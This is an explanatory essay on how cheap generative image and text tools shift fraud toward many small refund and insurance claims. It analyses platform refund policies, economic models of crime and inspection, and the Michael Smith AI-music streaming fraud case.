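# Cheap generative tools and the shift of fraud toward many small claims

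## How refund and small insurance claims are decided

A claim is a request for money back or compensation, such as a refund for a parcel that arrived broken, a warranty repair or an insurance payment for a dented door. The payer is whoever decides and funds the claim, usually a retailer, a marketplace or an insurer. Payers settle many small claims without seeing the damage, based on a photograph, a receipt or a few lines of description from the customer.

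Some of these claims are false. Forged evidence is a photo, video, receipt or document made or altered to support a false claim, with or without artificial intelligence (AI). In the past few years, image and text generators, which produce pictures or writing from a short typed instruction, have made such evidence very cheap to produce. How much that matters depends on what payers ask to see before they pay, and on who loses the money when they decide wrongly.

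### A damaged item

Suppose a buyer on eBay receives a lamp with a cracked base. Under eBay's *Manage returns, missing items, and refunds for sellers*, the seller has three business days to accept a return or offer another reasonable solution. Because the buyer reports damage rather than a change of mind, the seller must refund or replace the lamp and pay the return postage. The buyer normally sends the lamp back before getting a refund, so the seller can inspect the crack first.

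If the seller does not respond, eBay may refund the buyer, recover the money from the seller and let the buyer keep the lamp. If the buyer and seller do not agree within three business days, the seller can ask eBay to decide. A decision in the buyer's favour may put a mark on the seller's record. The seller then has 30 days to appeal with new evidence, such as photographs showing that nothing is wrong with the item. A seller who never got the lamp back can offer only photographs taken before sending it.

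*AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake*, from the trade site Practical Ecommerce, reports that many merchants refund cheap or perishable products without requiring a return, and that an employee approves the refund after looking at a photograph, the shopper's description and the delivery record. Amazon made this a standard option in August 2024 for independent sellers whose goods it stores and ships, according to Supply Chain Dive, and added a price control in November 2025, according to Retail Dive. Sellers can choose a maximum price between $1 and $75, below which Amazon may let a customer keep the item, according to Amazon's *Enroll in FBA Returnless Resolutions by price in the US*. The option excludes heavy goods, hazardous goods and gift cards, and is available only to customers without a history of returns abuse.

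Sellers pay for these refunds, and most replies to Amazon's announcement were hostile. One seller predicted that buyers would learn which products qualified within minutes on YouTube. Another pointed out that joining was voluntary and that buyers don't know in advance whether they will have to return the item.

Chinese marketplaces, which call the practice "refund only", have gone further. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual process, based on interviews with merchants and platform staff. The buyer pays the platform, not the merchant. When the buyer complains, the platform's software may approve the refund at once if the price is low enough or the messages contain certain keywords. Otherwise the merchant can ask for evidence, and if the merchant refuses the refund, the buyer can take the case to the platform. Merchants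 bear the cost and cannot opt out.

A platform can refund a buyer even when the merchant refuses. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞* (Xiao, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily*, describes the case of Li Ran, who runs an online clothes shop. A buyer asked for a refund without returning a garment that did not fit, and the two agreed that the buyer would cut it up first. The buyer's photograph showed a suspiciously regular cut, and the garment's bow and pattern were missing. When Li pointed out these oddities, the buyer withdrew the request, then filed it again the next day and asked the platform to step in. Li refused the refund, but the platform granted it anyway.

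When a shop sells its own goods, it bears the cost of any refund it approves. On a marketplace, the platform can approve a refund that the merchant pays for, while a buyer who is wrongly refused may stop using the platform. This gives the platform, but not the merchant, a reason to believe buyers.

### A dented door and a broken television

Small motor claims have moved in the same direction. A driver insured by GEICO, a large American motor insurer, can open a claim on a phone and choose a photo estimate. According to GEICO's *Easy Photo Estimate*, the driver takes ten pictures, including one of the vehicle's title or registration to prove ownership, which usually takes about 15 minutes. An adjuster, the employee who assesses the damage, reviews the pictures, writes an estimate and issues payment in as little as one business day. The driver takes the car to a body shop only after that, and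 the shop contacts the adjuster if the repair will cost more than the estimate. GEICO's *Switch and Save*, a marketing page, gives an average time of 26 hours from upload to payment.

The insurer can still send someone to inspect the damage. Amica, another American insurer, has a desk appraiser write the estimate from photographs "if possible" but reserves the right to require an in-person inspection.

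A claim for household contents, such as a television that a child has knocked over, depends more on documents. The British insurer Ageas, in *What will I need to provide*, lists pictures of the damaged item and quotes for repair or replacement, with receipts, valuations or proof of purchase "in some cases". If Ageas appoints a supplier to deal with the damage, the supplier carries out those checks. In *What documentation or proof do I need*, Urban Jungle is less strict about proof of ownership and value, and may accept photos of the item instead of a receipt. In Australia, the Financial Rights Legal Centre, which advises consumers, tells claimants that the amount of evidence they need depends on the nature and value of the claim. A small claim therefore tends to succeed with less evidence.

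The insurer bears the loss minus the excess (the deductible in American usage), which is the part of each claim that the customer pays. The excess sets a minimum size for a worthwhile insurance claim, and refunds have no such minimum. Nobody gains by inventing £80 of damage on a policy with a £100 excess, whereas an invented defect in an £8 phone case can bring in £8. For claims larger than the excess, it discourages false claims less than honest ones, because an honest claimant recovers only part of a real loss, while someone who invents the loss collects a smaller sum.

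Insurers can recover part of these losses through premiums, and a lawyer whom Xiao interviewed expects merchants to pass theirs on through higher prices. Honest customers are therefore likely to pay for undetected fraud even if no one questions their own claims.

### Why a photograph is enough

Insurers were using customers' photos to decide claims before generative tools threatened the practice. Claims Journal's *New Auto Claims Process Goes Digital in Allstate Mobile App* (2013) described a feature that let customers of the insurer Allstate send in photos and receive an estimate electronically. Photo and virtual estimates rose from under 1% of American motor claims volume in 2016 to 25.6% in 2024, according to figures from the claims-software company CCC in Autobody News' *Shops Writing Larger Percentage of Initial Estimates for Direct Repair Claims*. The rise seems to have levelled off,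 as the share for 2025 was 26.4% of inspections of repairable vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Auto Claims and Repair Becoming More Complex* (2026). Home insurance relies on photos even more. In a survey of 5,093 American homeowners who had recently claimed, 49% had submitted photos that the insurer used to estimate or pay the claim, according to JD Power's *Homeowners Insurance Claims Satisfaction Improves as Repair Cycle Times Improve* (2026).

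Retailers accept photographs largely because returns are expensive. Shopify, which sells software to online shops, puts the cost of processing a return at up to two-thirds of the sale price. That is an upper bound from a company with a product to sell, but it matters even if it holds only for some items. If the claim is honest, a merchant who insists on a return pays for postage, unpacking and inspection and gets back a damaged item. The return is worth the expense only if the claim is false or the item still has resale value. Practical Ecommerce observes that for cheap goods, shipping, handling and inspection would cost more than the merchandise is worth.

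Speed is the other reason. Retail Dive quotes the National Retail Federation, the American trade body, and the returns company Happy Returns as saying that shoppers mostly want returns "free, fast, and frictionless". In JD Power's *Fully Digital Claims Processing Drives High Customer Satisfaction* (2025), 52% of customers who rated their digital claim experience "poor" or "just OK" were likely to leave their insurer, against 4% of those who rated it "excellent" or "perfect". The answers concern intentions, and the rating covers the whole digital experience, so the gap does not measure the effect of speed alone. The homeowners' survey assesses speed separately, ranking the time taken to settle third in importance among eight influences on satisfaction, after the fairness of the settlement and the level of trust. This makes it harder for insurers to add checks, which slow the payment and may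 also make customers think the insurer does not believe them.

### Kinds of false claim

Return fraud means getting a refund by deception, for example with a photograph of a crack that does not exist. Return abuse means exploiting a return policy without outright forgery, as when a customer wears a dress to a wedding and sends it back. Companies do not always separate the two. eBay's advice on buyers who abuse returns includes people who falsely report an item as "not as described" to avoid return postage and restocking fees, which a strict reader would call fraud. Retailers that define fraud differently will report different amounts of it, even if their customers behave identically.

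Opportunistic fraud comes from ordinary customers who make false or inflated claims on their own purchases or policies. For example, a householder who has been burgled may add a camera they never owned to the list of stolen items. Organised fraudsters file false claims repeatedly, across many accounts, shops or policies, and often buy goods or take out cover for the purpose. The best-known example in motor insurance is "crash for cash", in which fraudsters stage a collision and claim for it. Zhang and colleagues note that sellers on messaging services now distribute "refund-fraud-as-a-service" software. This makes the boundary between the two types less firm, because a customer with a grievance about a single order can buy methods that used to belong to professionals.

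### Forging before and after image generators

People forged claims long before generative image tools existed. Verisk, a data company that sells fraud detection to insurers, describes two old schemes that require no photo editing. Some claimants submit a photo from an earlier loss as new damage, which is hard to catch if they have changed insurers and the new one has no record of the photo. Others download a photo of somebody else's damage. Verisk also helped one insurer investigate an appraiser who had submitted 170 duplicate photos over two years, on claims that paid out more than $1 million.

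Some fraudsters fake evidence with ordinary editing software. Autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims* includes examples from the British insurer Admiral of a damaged car whose number plate was changed so that the owner could claim twice, and of rear damage added to a vehicle in Photoshop. In The Independent's *Insurers warn about fake and manipulated images being used in claims*, insurers said that fraudsters who might once have staged a crash could now falsify the registration number, the damage or the supporting documents, sometimes for a car that an insurer had already written off.

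According to Practical Ecommerce, refund fraud used to require significant skill in photo editing and document alteration, plus a working knowledge of how the merchant handled claims. The crudest fraud took less skill, since anyone could download a picture of a broken vase. But the picture rarely showed the vase the merchant had sold, and an image search could turn up the original picture. To get a convincing photo of the right vase broken at home, a forger had to be good with Photoshop or actually break the vase.

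Generative tools removed most of that difficulty. Verisk dates the change in mainstream software to September 2023, when Adobe added a generative fill tool to Photoshop. The user marks part of a real photograph and describes what should appear there, and the program paints it in to match the surroundings. Many phones now have similar functions built in. Because buyers can start with a real photo of the item in their own home, the result fits the claim better than a borrowed photo usually did. Practical Ecommerce lists similar uses of text generators, including complaints tailored to a merchant's return policy, invented chats in which the merchant appears to approve a refund, and several versions of one claim for use at different shops.

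Generating a fake picture to support a refund claim costs almost nothing. *Can a Small Home-Goods Shop Replace Its Product Shoot With AI Images* (Roque, 2026) reports a test for a business website in which 27 images cost $0.61, a little over two cents each. That figure excludes the morning's work, and the images were ordinary product pictures, whereas a forger may need several attempts to make a convincing fake. Even ten attempts would cost less than 25 cents, a small fraction of an $8 refund.

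Faking the evidence for a false claim now takes far less money, time and skill. A fraudster still needs an order or a policy, and an account in good standing, and still risks losing the account or being prosecuted. The payer's work has not become correspondingly easier. The lawyer in Xiao's article points out that a buyer can easily send an AI picture while the merchant struggles to prove what it is, partly because platforms compress uploaded images and may destroy the original data.

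### Two separate questions

Evidence that cheap generative tools are shifting fraud toward many small claims would be a rise in false low-value claims, either from customers who would not have bothered before or from organised groups that can now file in bulk. Good counts are scarce. Practical Ecommerce, though concerned about AI-aided claims, found no trustworthy figures for how common they are among American shoppers.

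If payers respond to fraud by distrusting everyone, honest claimants should face more demands for returns and extra photographs, slower payment, and more false positives, meaning honest claims that are flagged or refused as fraudulent. Payers' distrust doesn't necessarily track the amount of fraud. A retailer that has read alarming reports may tighten its rules before its own losses change, and a platform may keep paying as forged claims multiply because merchants bear the cost. Payers can also distrust selectively, as Amazon does when it reserves refunds without a return for customers with a clean record.

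## How cheaper forgery changes which claims are worth faking

A forger who expects $2,000 from a false claim has little reason to care whether the picture costs $20 or 20 cents to make, but for a $10 refund that difference determines whether the fraud is profitable. Cheaper forgery should therefore matter most for small claims. An economic model of crime from the 1960s gives a way to estimate how much it lowers the value of the smallest claim worth faking.

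### The smallest claim worth faking

The economist Gary Becker published the model in 1968, when theories of crime ranged from inherited traits to family upbringing and disenchantment with society. Becker assumed instead that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else (*Crime and Punishment*, 1974 reprint). On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. Becker's main interest was how much a society should spend on enforcement. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that because fighting crime is also costly, the amount of crime that minimises society's total loss can be above zero.

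Becker's offender keeps the proceeds even after a conviction and then pays a penalty. False claims need one change, because a payer who spots the forgery does not pay. Let v be the claim value, the amount paid if the claim succeeds, and c the forging cost, meaning the money, time and skill that go into the evidence for one false claim. Let p be the chance that the payer catches the claim, and F the penalty, which is whatever the claimant then loses beyond the claim itself, such as an account, a policy or their liberty. With probability 1 − p the claimant gains v − c. With probability p the claimant loses c + F. The average profit per claim is

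(1 − p)v − c − pF

and this is positive only if v is larger than

v* = (c + pF) / (1 − p).

The numerator is the average cost of an attempt. This is the forging cost, which the claimant always pays, plus the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Dividing by 1 − p accounts for the claims that bring in nothing.

Suppose payers catch 5% of false claims and a caught claimant loses something worth $100, an expected loss of $5 per claim. If a convincing picture takes $20 of time and skill, the smallest claim worth faking is $25 / 0.95, or about $26. If the picture costs 20 cents, enough for eight or nine generated images at the price in Roque's test, the smallest claim worth faking is $5.20 / 0.95, or about $5.50. The table also shows the result for a claimant with nothing to lose.

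| Forging cost (c) | Smallest claim worth faking, penalty of $100 | Smallest claim worth faking, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $26.32 | $21.05 |
| $0.20 | $5.47 | $0.21 |

The inputs are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on them. The penalty makes only a modest difference to the threshold when forging is expensive, but accounts for almost all of it once forging is nearly free. Even if forging costs nothing, the claimant who would lose $100 if caught needs a claim above $5.26 to expect a profit. To raise the threshold back to $26, a payer would have to increase the penalty to about $500 or catch about 21% of false claims instead of 5%.

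The penalty of losing an account varies widely between people. A customer who has used the same marketplace for ten years may value the account at far more than $100, while someone who opens an account to commit fraud and then abandons it loses almost nothing. Even if both use the same image generator, a claim must therefore reach some minimum size before it is worth faking for the established customer, while there is practically no minimum for the person with disposable accounts.

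In insurance, the excess also raises the smallest claim worth faking. With an excess of $100, a claimant must invent $126 of damage when forgery is expensive and $105 when it is cheap. That threshold falls by about a sixth, whereas the threshold for refunds falls by about four fifths. If the model is roughly right, new small claims should show up in refunds much more than in insurance.

Becker also included a person's willingness to break the law among the influences on crime. The formula above leaves it out, but it is easy to add as a further cost. Take someone so reluctant to cheat that they would need an extra $50 to do it. Cheaper forgery lowers their threshold from $79 to $58, so an $8 phone case is still not worth lying about. The number of small false claims therefore depends on how many customers have weak scruples as well as on the price of a picture. The formula also assumes that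 people care only about the average result. Someone who dislikes risk would want a larger claim before trying, and someone who enjoys risk would settle for a smaller one.

Raising the chance of detection on a $100 claim from 5% to 10% cuts the claimant's expected profit by $10, while doubling the penalty from $100 to $200 cuts it by only $5, because a caught claimant loses the payout as well as paying the penalty. Becker reported a similar pattern in American data on seven felonies, where the chance of conviction usually had more effect than the severity of the punishment, though he attributed this to offenders generally liking risk.

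### More small claims, but not fewer large ones

Cutting the cost of forgery from $20 to 20 cents adds $19.80 to the expected profit on a false claim of any size. On a $10 claim, an expected loss of $15.50 becomes an expected gain of $4.30. On a $5,000 claim, the expected profit rises from $4,725 to about $4,745. Because large claims remain profitable, the model predicts that fraudsters will add small claims without making fewer large ones, which lowers the average value of a false claim.

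Easier forgery would move fraud away from large claims only if something else were scarce, most obviously the fraudster's time. Suppose forging a picture by hand takes an hour and generating one takes three minutes. A false $40 refund claim needs only the picture, but a $2,000 motor claim also takes four hours of phone calls and garage visits. Ignoring detection, the refund earns $40 an hour and the motor claim $400 when the picture is forged by hand. With a generator, the refund earns $800 an hour and the motor claim about $494. A full-time fraudster with enough orders and accounts would then switch to refunds. Becker allowed for this kind of substitution and cited evidence that offenders move between crimes. This reasoning does not apply to an ordinary customer who makes one false claim a year and is not short of time.

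New false claims can come from people who could always forge evidence but didn't think small claims were worth the effort. A skilled photo editor might have spent an hour faking a photo for a claim on a $300 jacket, but not for one on a $15 mug. With a generator, the claim on the mug becomes worth the effort too.

New false claims can also come from people who previously lacked the skill to forge evidence. Suppose the evidence costs a practised editor $5 and a novice $60, because the novice has to learn the software or pay someone. With a $100 penalty and a 5% chance of detection, the smallest claim worth faking is about $10.50 for the editor and $68 for the novice. If both can use a generator at 20 cents, both thresholds drop to $5.47. Little changes for the editor, but the novice can now profit from a $15 claim or a $60 one, so unskilled people add medium-sized claims as well as small ones.

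Generative tools let one person file many claims, because they can produce the twentieth complaint as easily as the first, with different wording and a different picture each time. But a payer who links the claims is more likely to catch them, and a filer who loses an account also loses the income from any further claims it could have supported. Bulk filing is therefore most profitable for someone who can replace accounts cheaply.

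If the new claims came from ordinary customers, they would be spread across many accounts with one or two doubtful claims each, often after years of honest purchases. Bulk filing would instead produce clusters of claims that share an address, a device or a payment card.

### Why criminals used to ignore small targets

Computer crime researchers worked through a similar problem before image generators existed. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010), a researcher at Microsoft, asked why only a small fraction of internet users come to harm each year when so many neglect basic security. Herley attributed this to the attackers' costs. Scalable attacks cost almost the same no matter how many people the attacker goes after, while targeted attacks take effort for each victim.

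Spam is the standard scalable attack. Once the infrastructure exists, sending ten million phishing emails costs barely more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a Threatpost report on Herley's work. An attacker who has to work on each person separately reaches orders of magnitude fewer people, and so has to pick targets worth much more than average. Since fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, that means ignoring almost everybody. A related Microsoft report, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), gives the example of a bank customer whose password is the dog's name. Knowing the name may open the occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

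Refund fraud used to divide in much the same way. Some fraudsters used borrowed pictures that could be sent to any shop, while others carefully edited a photo of the actual item, which was worth the effort only if the item was expensive.

In a later paper, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) showed that attacking everyone is profitable if d > C / (G + C), where d is the share of targets that yield anything, G is the net gain from a successful attack, and C is the cost of an attempt. If 1% of targets are viable, the gain must be more than 99 times the cost. For claims, d is the share that payers approve and G is v − c, which gives the same condition as the formula for v* with no penalty.

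If forging costs 20 cents and there is no penalty, a $10 false claim is worth filing as long as more than 2% of such claims succeed. A payer who refused 95% of them would still leave the forger an average profit of 30 cents per claim. When forging costs this little, refusing most forged claims will not stop people from filing them, so the payer also needs some way to make failed attempts costly.

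Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, doubts that the cost of an attack ever reaches zero. If an attack were free, criminals would aim it at every target continuously, and spam would drown out all other email. Herley therefore calls cost the "principal brake on attacker effort". Infrastructure costs money, and mass attacks are conspicuous, so they alert defenders and attract competitors. Turning access into cash is often the hardest step. A thief with a stolen bank password, for instance, still needs an accomplice to receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form.

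That last obstacle is much smaller for false claims, since the payer sends the money to the claimant voluntarily. The other obstacles remain, because a fraudster needs orders or policies to claim on, and a thousand claims for cracked mugs from one town would be easy to notice.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, weaken the trade-off between reaching many victims and tailoring the attack to each. They value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have mostly left small programs alone. If a model does the searching, that fixed cost falls and small targets become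 worth attacking. Criminals can also use a model to study each victim, for example by searching stolen messages for blackmail material, instead of locking everyone's files and demanding the same ransom.

The argument holds even if models are less skilled than expert hackers. If a tenth of attempts fail because the model makes something up, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the value. Carlini and colleagues tested part of the idea on half a million emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Conventional scanning software cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 passwords, with just under 70% of its hits correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct, but cost between $60 and $100. At those prices, the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents, and Carlini and colleagues expected prices to keep falling.

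A generated photograph of a specific damaged lamp, made for a specific shop with a complaint that fits its returns policy, combines tailoring and low cost in the same way. The comparison is limited because Herley and Carlini et al. both consider attackers who choose among millions of separate victims, most of whom never learn about the others, whereas a refund fraudster applies repeatedly to a few large payers. These payers can keep records of every claim, so a larger number of false claims gives them more information as well as more losses.

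### Michael Smith's streaming royalties

The best-documented American case of one person using generated material to collect many tiny payments comes from music streaming. Platforms such as Spotify pay rights holders a royalty, often less than a cent, each time somebody plays a song. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used automated accounts from about 2017 to 2024 to play songs he owned.

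In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a calculation of his income from automated plays. He had 1,040 automated accounts that could each play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 in total. At half a cent per play, that came to $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

Smith needed many songs, because a few tracks with enormous play counts would have attracted attention. In May 2019 he told an associate that "if we get too many streams on one song it comes down". He tried a music publicist's catalogue, then offered the fake plays as a service to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. From 2018 the head of an AI music company supplied them. Their agreement gave Smith between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. The minimum fee works out at 20 cents to $2 a song. Smith invented names for the songs and artists, including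 "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calorie Screams".

WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports that Smith's scheme generated 80.9 million plays in a single month of 2023. The indictment refers to hundreds of thousands of songs. If Smith had spread that month's plays evenly over 200,000 of them, each song would have had about 400 plays and earned around $2.

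In the model, the generated songs mainly lowered p, the chance of detection, by letting Smith keep each request for money small enough to look ordinary. Even before the AI songs, each play cost him very little and the payments were tiny. He still had other costs. Opening thousands of accounts was so laborious that he paid people in the United States and abroad to type in the details, and he spent more than $1.3 million of the royalties on debit cards, mostly to pay for subscriptions in false names.

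Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. The charge carried a maximum of five years in prison (Music Business Worldwide, *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*). He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to The Music Network, less than the $10 million or more that prosecutors had first alleged. On 6 October 2026 Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026), which describes the conviction as the first of its kind in the United States. An industry group, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, told the court that a "perceived lack of a legal risk" encourages people to attempt such fraud, in effect arguing that pF is too low.

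Smith exploited a royalty system that counts plays automatically, which is easier to exploit in bulk than a returns desk. His case shows that one determined person can live off half-cent payments for years, but it isn't evidence about whether ordinary customers will start making false refund claims for items like mugs.

### Inflated large claims

The calculation so far uses the same forging cost and the same chance of detection for every claim. Letting either one vary can make large claims more worth faking.

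Large claims often need more paperwork. A householder who invents the theft of a dozen valuables may have to produce a dozen receipts. If each costs $20 to forge by hand and 20 cents with a generator, the generator cuts the total from $240 to $2.40, a saving of nearly $238. Someone who needs a single picture saves $19.80.

Better forgeries may also be harder to catch, and a lower chance of detection is worth more on a larger claim. Reducing the chance of detection, p, by one percentage point raises the expected profit by 1% of v + F, the value of the claim plus the penalty. With a penalty of $100, that is $1.50 on a $50 claim and $51 on a $5,000 claim. Small claims therefore gain the most in proportion to their size if generative tools mainly make forgeries cheaper, but people who already file large claims gain the most if the tools mainly make forgeries more convincing.

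Inflating a genuine claim is even easier. A driver with a real $600 dent and a $100 excess would receive $500. If the driver edits the photograph to show $1,800 of damage, the payment rises to $1,700. The excess doesn't discourage the extra $1,200, because the genuine damage already exceeds it. The policy and the accident are real, the picture is mostly real, and no additional claim appears in the insurer's records.

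However, payers generally examine large claims more closely, and an inspector who visits the car can see that the damage in a photograph isn't there. If the chance of detection, p, rises steeply enough with the claim's value, v, large false claims remain unattractive even with convincing pictures. Both predictions can also be true for different people, since shoppers may file new small refund claims while policyholders exaggerate real losses.

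| | Many new small claims | Inflated large claims |
|---|---|---|
| Number of false claims | Rises, possibly a lot | Changes little |
| Average value of a false claim | Falls | Rises |
| Mix of claim types | More refunds for cheap goods, settled on a photo; more invented losses just above the excess | More genuine motor and property claims with added damage, items or invoices |

The average size of a false claim can mislead on its own. Suppose a payer loses $2 million a year to 1,000 false claims averaging $2,000. If 1,000 new claims of $40 arrive, the count doubles and the average falls to $1,020, but the total loss rises by only 2%. If the original claimants instead inflate their claims by a quarter, the count stays at 1,000 and the total rises by 25%. If both happen, the count doubles and the average drops to $1,270, even though almost all the extra loss came from the large claims. A useful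 test needs separate counts for small and large claims.

Figures for detected fraud leave out the false claims that payers miss, and payers find false claims mostly among the ones they check. British insurers detected fewer false claims in 2025 than in 2024, and the average value of those claims was higher. This resembles the pattern for inflated claims, but insurers that concentrated their investigators on large claims would report the same figures even if small false claims were multiplying unnoticed.

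Comparing products within one retailer would be more informative. If cheap forgery is driving new claims, damage reports should rise much more for products that the retailer refunds based on a photograph alone than for similar products that customers must send back. Claims should also cluster just below the price at which the retailer starts to require a return, if customers have worked out what that price is.

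## Why payers leave small claims unchecked

A forger's chance of getting caught depends on how many claims the payer checks, and checking costs money. Getting a cracked lamp back or sending an adjuster to look at a dented door costs about the same whatever the claim is worth, so payers have good reason to pay small claims without checking them.

### When a check pays for itself

Let the checking cost k be what a payer spends to establish whether one claim is true, and let the false share π be the fraction of filed claims that are false. Checking a claim worth v saves the payer v if the claim is false and nothing if it is true. The average saving is therefore πv, so checking saves money on average only if πv is greater than k.

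Suppose a check costs $15. If 2% of claims are false, the payer spends an average of $750 on 50 checks to find one false claim, so only claims above $750 are worth checking. If 10% are false, that threshold falls to $150. Checking a $20 refund when 2% of claims are false costs $15 and saves an average of 40 cents. Some Chinese platforms automatically approve refunds below 20 yuan (about $3), and checking these at $15 each would lose money even if every claim were false.

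Catching a fraudulent claim saves money for whoever funds the claim. A marketplace that refunds buyers with the merchant's money therefore has little reason to pay for checks on claims of any size, unless it fears that merchants will leave.

### When forgers and payers react to each other

Forgers respond to how often payers check, so the share of claims that are false can change. Economists call this an inspection game. The payer chooses how often to check, would-be forgers choose whether to file a false claim, and each side anticipates the other. We assume for now that checks are always right, that forgers know how often payers check, and that plenty of people are willing to forge.

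If payers never checked, false claims would multiply until checking became worthwhile. Checking every claim would deter all forgery, so the money spent on checks would be wasted. The equilibrium lies between these extremes, where neither payers nor forgers can gain by changing their behaviour.

For the payer, this happens when a check saves exactly what it costs, so πv = k and

π = k / v.

If checking a claim costs $15, the share of claims that are false settles at 75% for $20 claims, 10% for $150 claims and 1% for $1,500 claims.

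For the forger, it happens when a false claim makes no profit on average. Let a be the checking rate, the fraction of claims that the payer checks. Because checks are always right, a is also the chance of getting caught, and the formula for v*, the smallest claim worth faking, rearranges to

a = (v − c) / (v + F).

Here c is the forging cost and F the penalty, which the table sets at $100.

| Claim value (v) | False share (π) | Checking rate, forging cost $20 | Checking rate, forging cost $0.20 |
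|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 75% | Nobody forges | 16.5% |
| $60 | 25% | 25.0% | 37.4% |
| $150 | 10% | 52.0% | 59.9% |
| $1,500 | 1% | 92.5% | 93.7% |

The 75% false share for a $20 claim applies only once forging is cheap, since forging a $20 claim makes no profit if the forgery costs $20. The checking rates for $1,500 claims are very high because the penalty is small. If a forger risked losing $10,000, for example through prosecution, checking 13% of those claims would be enough to deter forgery.

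When the forging cost falls from $20 to 20 cents, payers check 60% of $150 claims instead of 52%, so honest claimants are checked more often too. The false share stays at 10% because the forging cost appears only in the formula for the checking rate. When forging becomes cheaper, more people file false claims, which makes each check more profitable. Payers then check more until forging is no more rewarding than before. Until they catch up, the false share is higher than 10%, so the model is consistent with a surge of forged claims soon after a new tool appears.

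Of 1,000 claims worth $150 each, 900 are honest and 100 are false. Cheaper forgery raises the number of honest claims that payers check from 468 to 539, and the number of false claims that succeed falls from 48 to 40. The payer's total cost stays at $15,000 because it spends about $1,190 more on checks and loses about $1,190 less to forgers. Forgers break even on average in both cases. The extra burden falls on honest claimants, who have to wait or send more evidence.

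With no penalty, the checking rate for a $150 claim rises from 87% to nearly 100%. Payers whose claimants can discard their accounts must therefore check almost every claim or accept the losses.

*Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2012) reaches the same result for the false share in a model of insurance. In the model, policyholders can invent an accident for free but risk a litigation cost if an audit exposes them, so the result already covers the case where forging costs nothing.

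### Two cases in which fraud does rise

If a check costs more than the claim is worth, the payer loses money by checking, even if every claim is false. A $15 check on a $10 claim, for example, loses at least $5. When forging the evidence cost $20, nobody had a reason to fake a $10 claim. If forging it costs 20 cents, a forger makes $9.80 per claim, and the payer still has no financial reason to check. The only limits on false claims are then people's scruples and the number of orders they can claim on.

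It also fails for claims that used to attract too few forgers to justify checks. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 honest damage claims for $60 items, and checking is worthwhile only if at least a quarter of all claims are false, which would take about 333 false claims. If only 20 customers know how to edit a photograph and each files one false claim, about 2% of claims are false, so the shop does better to pay them all. If image generators bring in another 180 forgers, the false share rises to nearly 17% and the shop's losses rise from $1,200 to $12,000, but checking is still not worthwhile. The shop starts checking only when there are more than 333 forgers, and from then on the false share stays at 25%.

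This second case is probably the most realistic for small refunds, because the share of false claims that would justify checks is so high. A shop would probably stop refunding $20 claims on the basis of a photo, and require everyone to return the item, long before three quarters of those claims were false.

### Free lies and costly lies

Economists model insurance fraud in two main ways, and Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, still organises the subject around them. In models of costly verification, claimants can lie for free but the insurer can pay to find out the truth. In models of costly falsification, the insurer sees only what claimants show it, but claimants incur a cost if they misrepresent their loss.

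The verification approach goes back to *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), which considers two people who share a risk when only one of them can see the outcome. The other can learn it only through verification, which the first person pays for. If an insurer paid $80 for one unchecked report and $120 for another, everybody would make the report that earns $120, so the insurer must pay the same amount for every report it doesn't verify. In Townsend's insurance example that amount is zero. Policyholders bear small losses themselves, and the insurer verifies and pays the larger ones. This is one explanation for the excess in insurance policies.

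Claimants in Townsend's model need only words, so near-zero forging costs don't change the model, but they do make real claims more like it. Photographs allowed payers to pay different amounts for different unchecked claims, since a picture of $120 of damage was hard to produce without $120 of damage. If anyone can produce that picture, a photograph is no better evidence than the claimant's word, and payers should stop varying unchecked payments according to what it shows. An insurer can refuse small claims by raising the excess, but an eBay seller must refund a buyer who reports damage, however cheap the item.

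Townsend also showed that random checks can be better for both sides than verifying every claim of a certain kind, since the threat of a check can keep people honest at a lower cost. With heavier penalties, payers can check fewer claims. If a forged picture costs 20 cents to make and the penalty is $10,000, checking about 1.5% of $150 claims would deter forgery.

Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, assumed that the outcome is public but that one side can falsify it at a cost. They looked for the best contract that gives nobody a reason to falsify. Under that contract, the payment stays constant over one range of outcomes and then rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar. For example, if faking each extra dollar of damage costs 30 cents, the insurer can pay up to 30 cents more for each extra dollar claimed without tempting anyone to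 exaggerate. If faking costs only one cent, the payment can rise by only one cent. If faking is free, the insurer has to pay everyone the same, which provides no protection against large losses, unless it goes back to verifying claims, as in Townsend's model.

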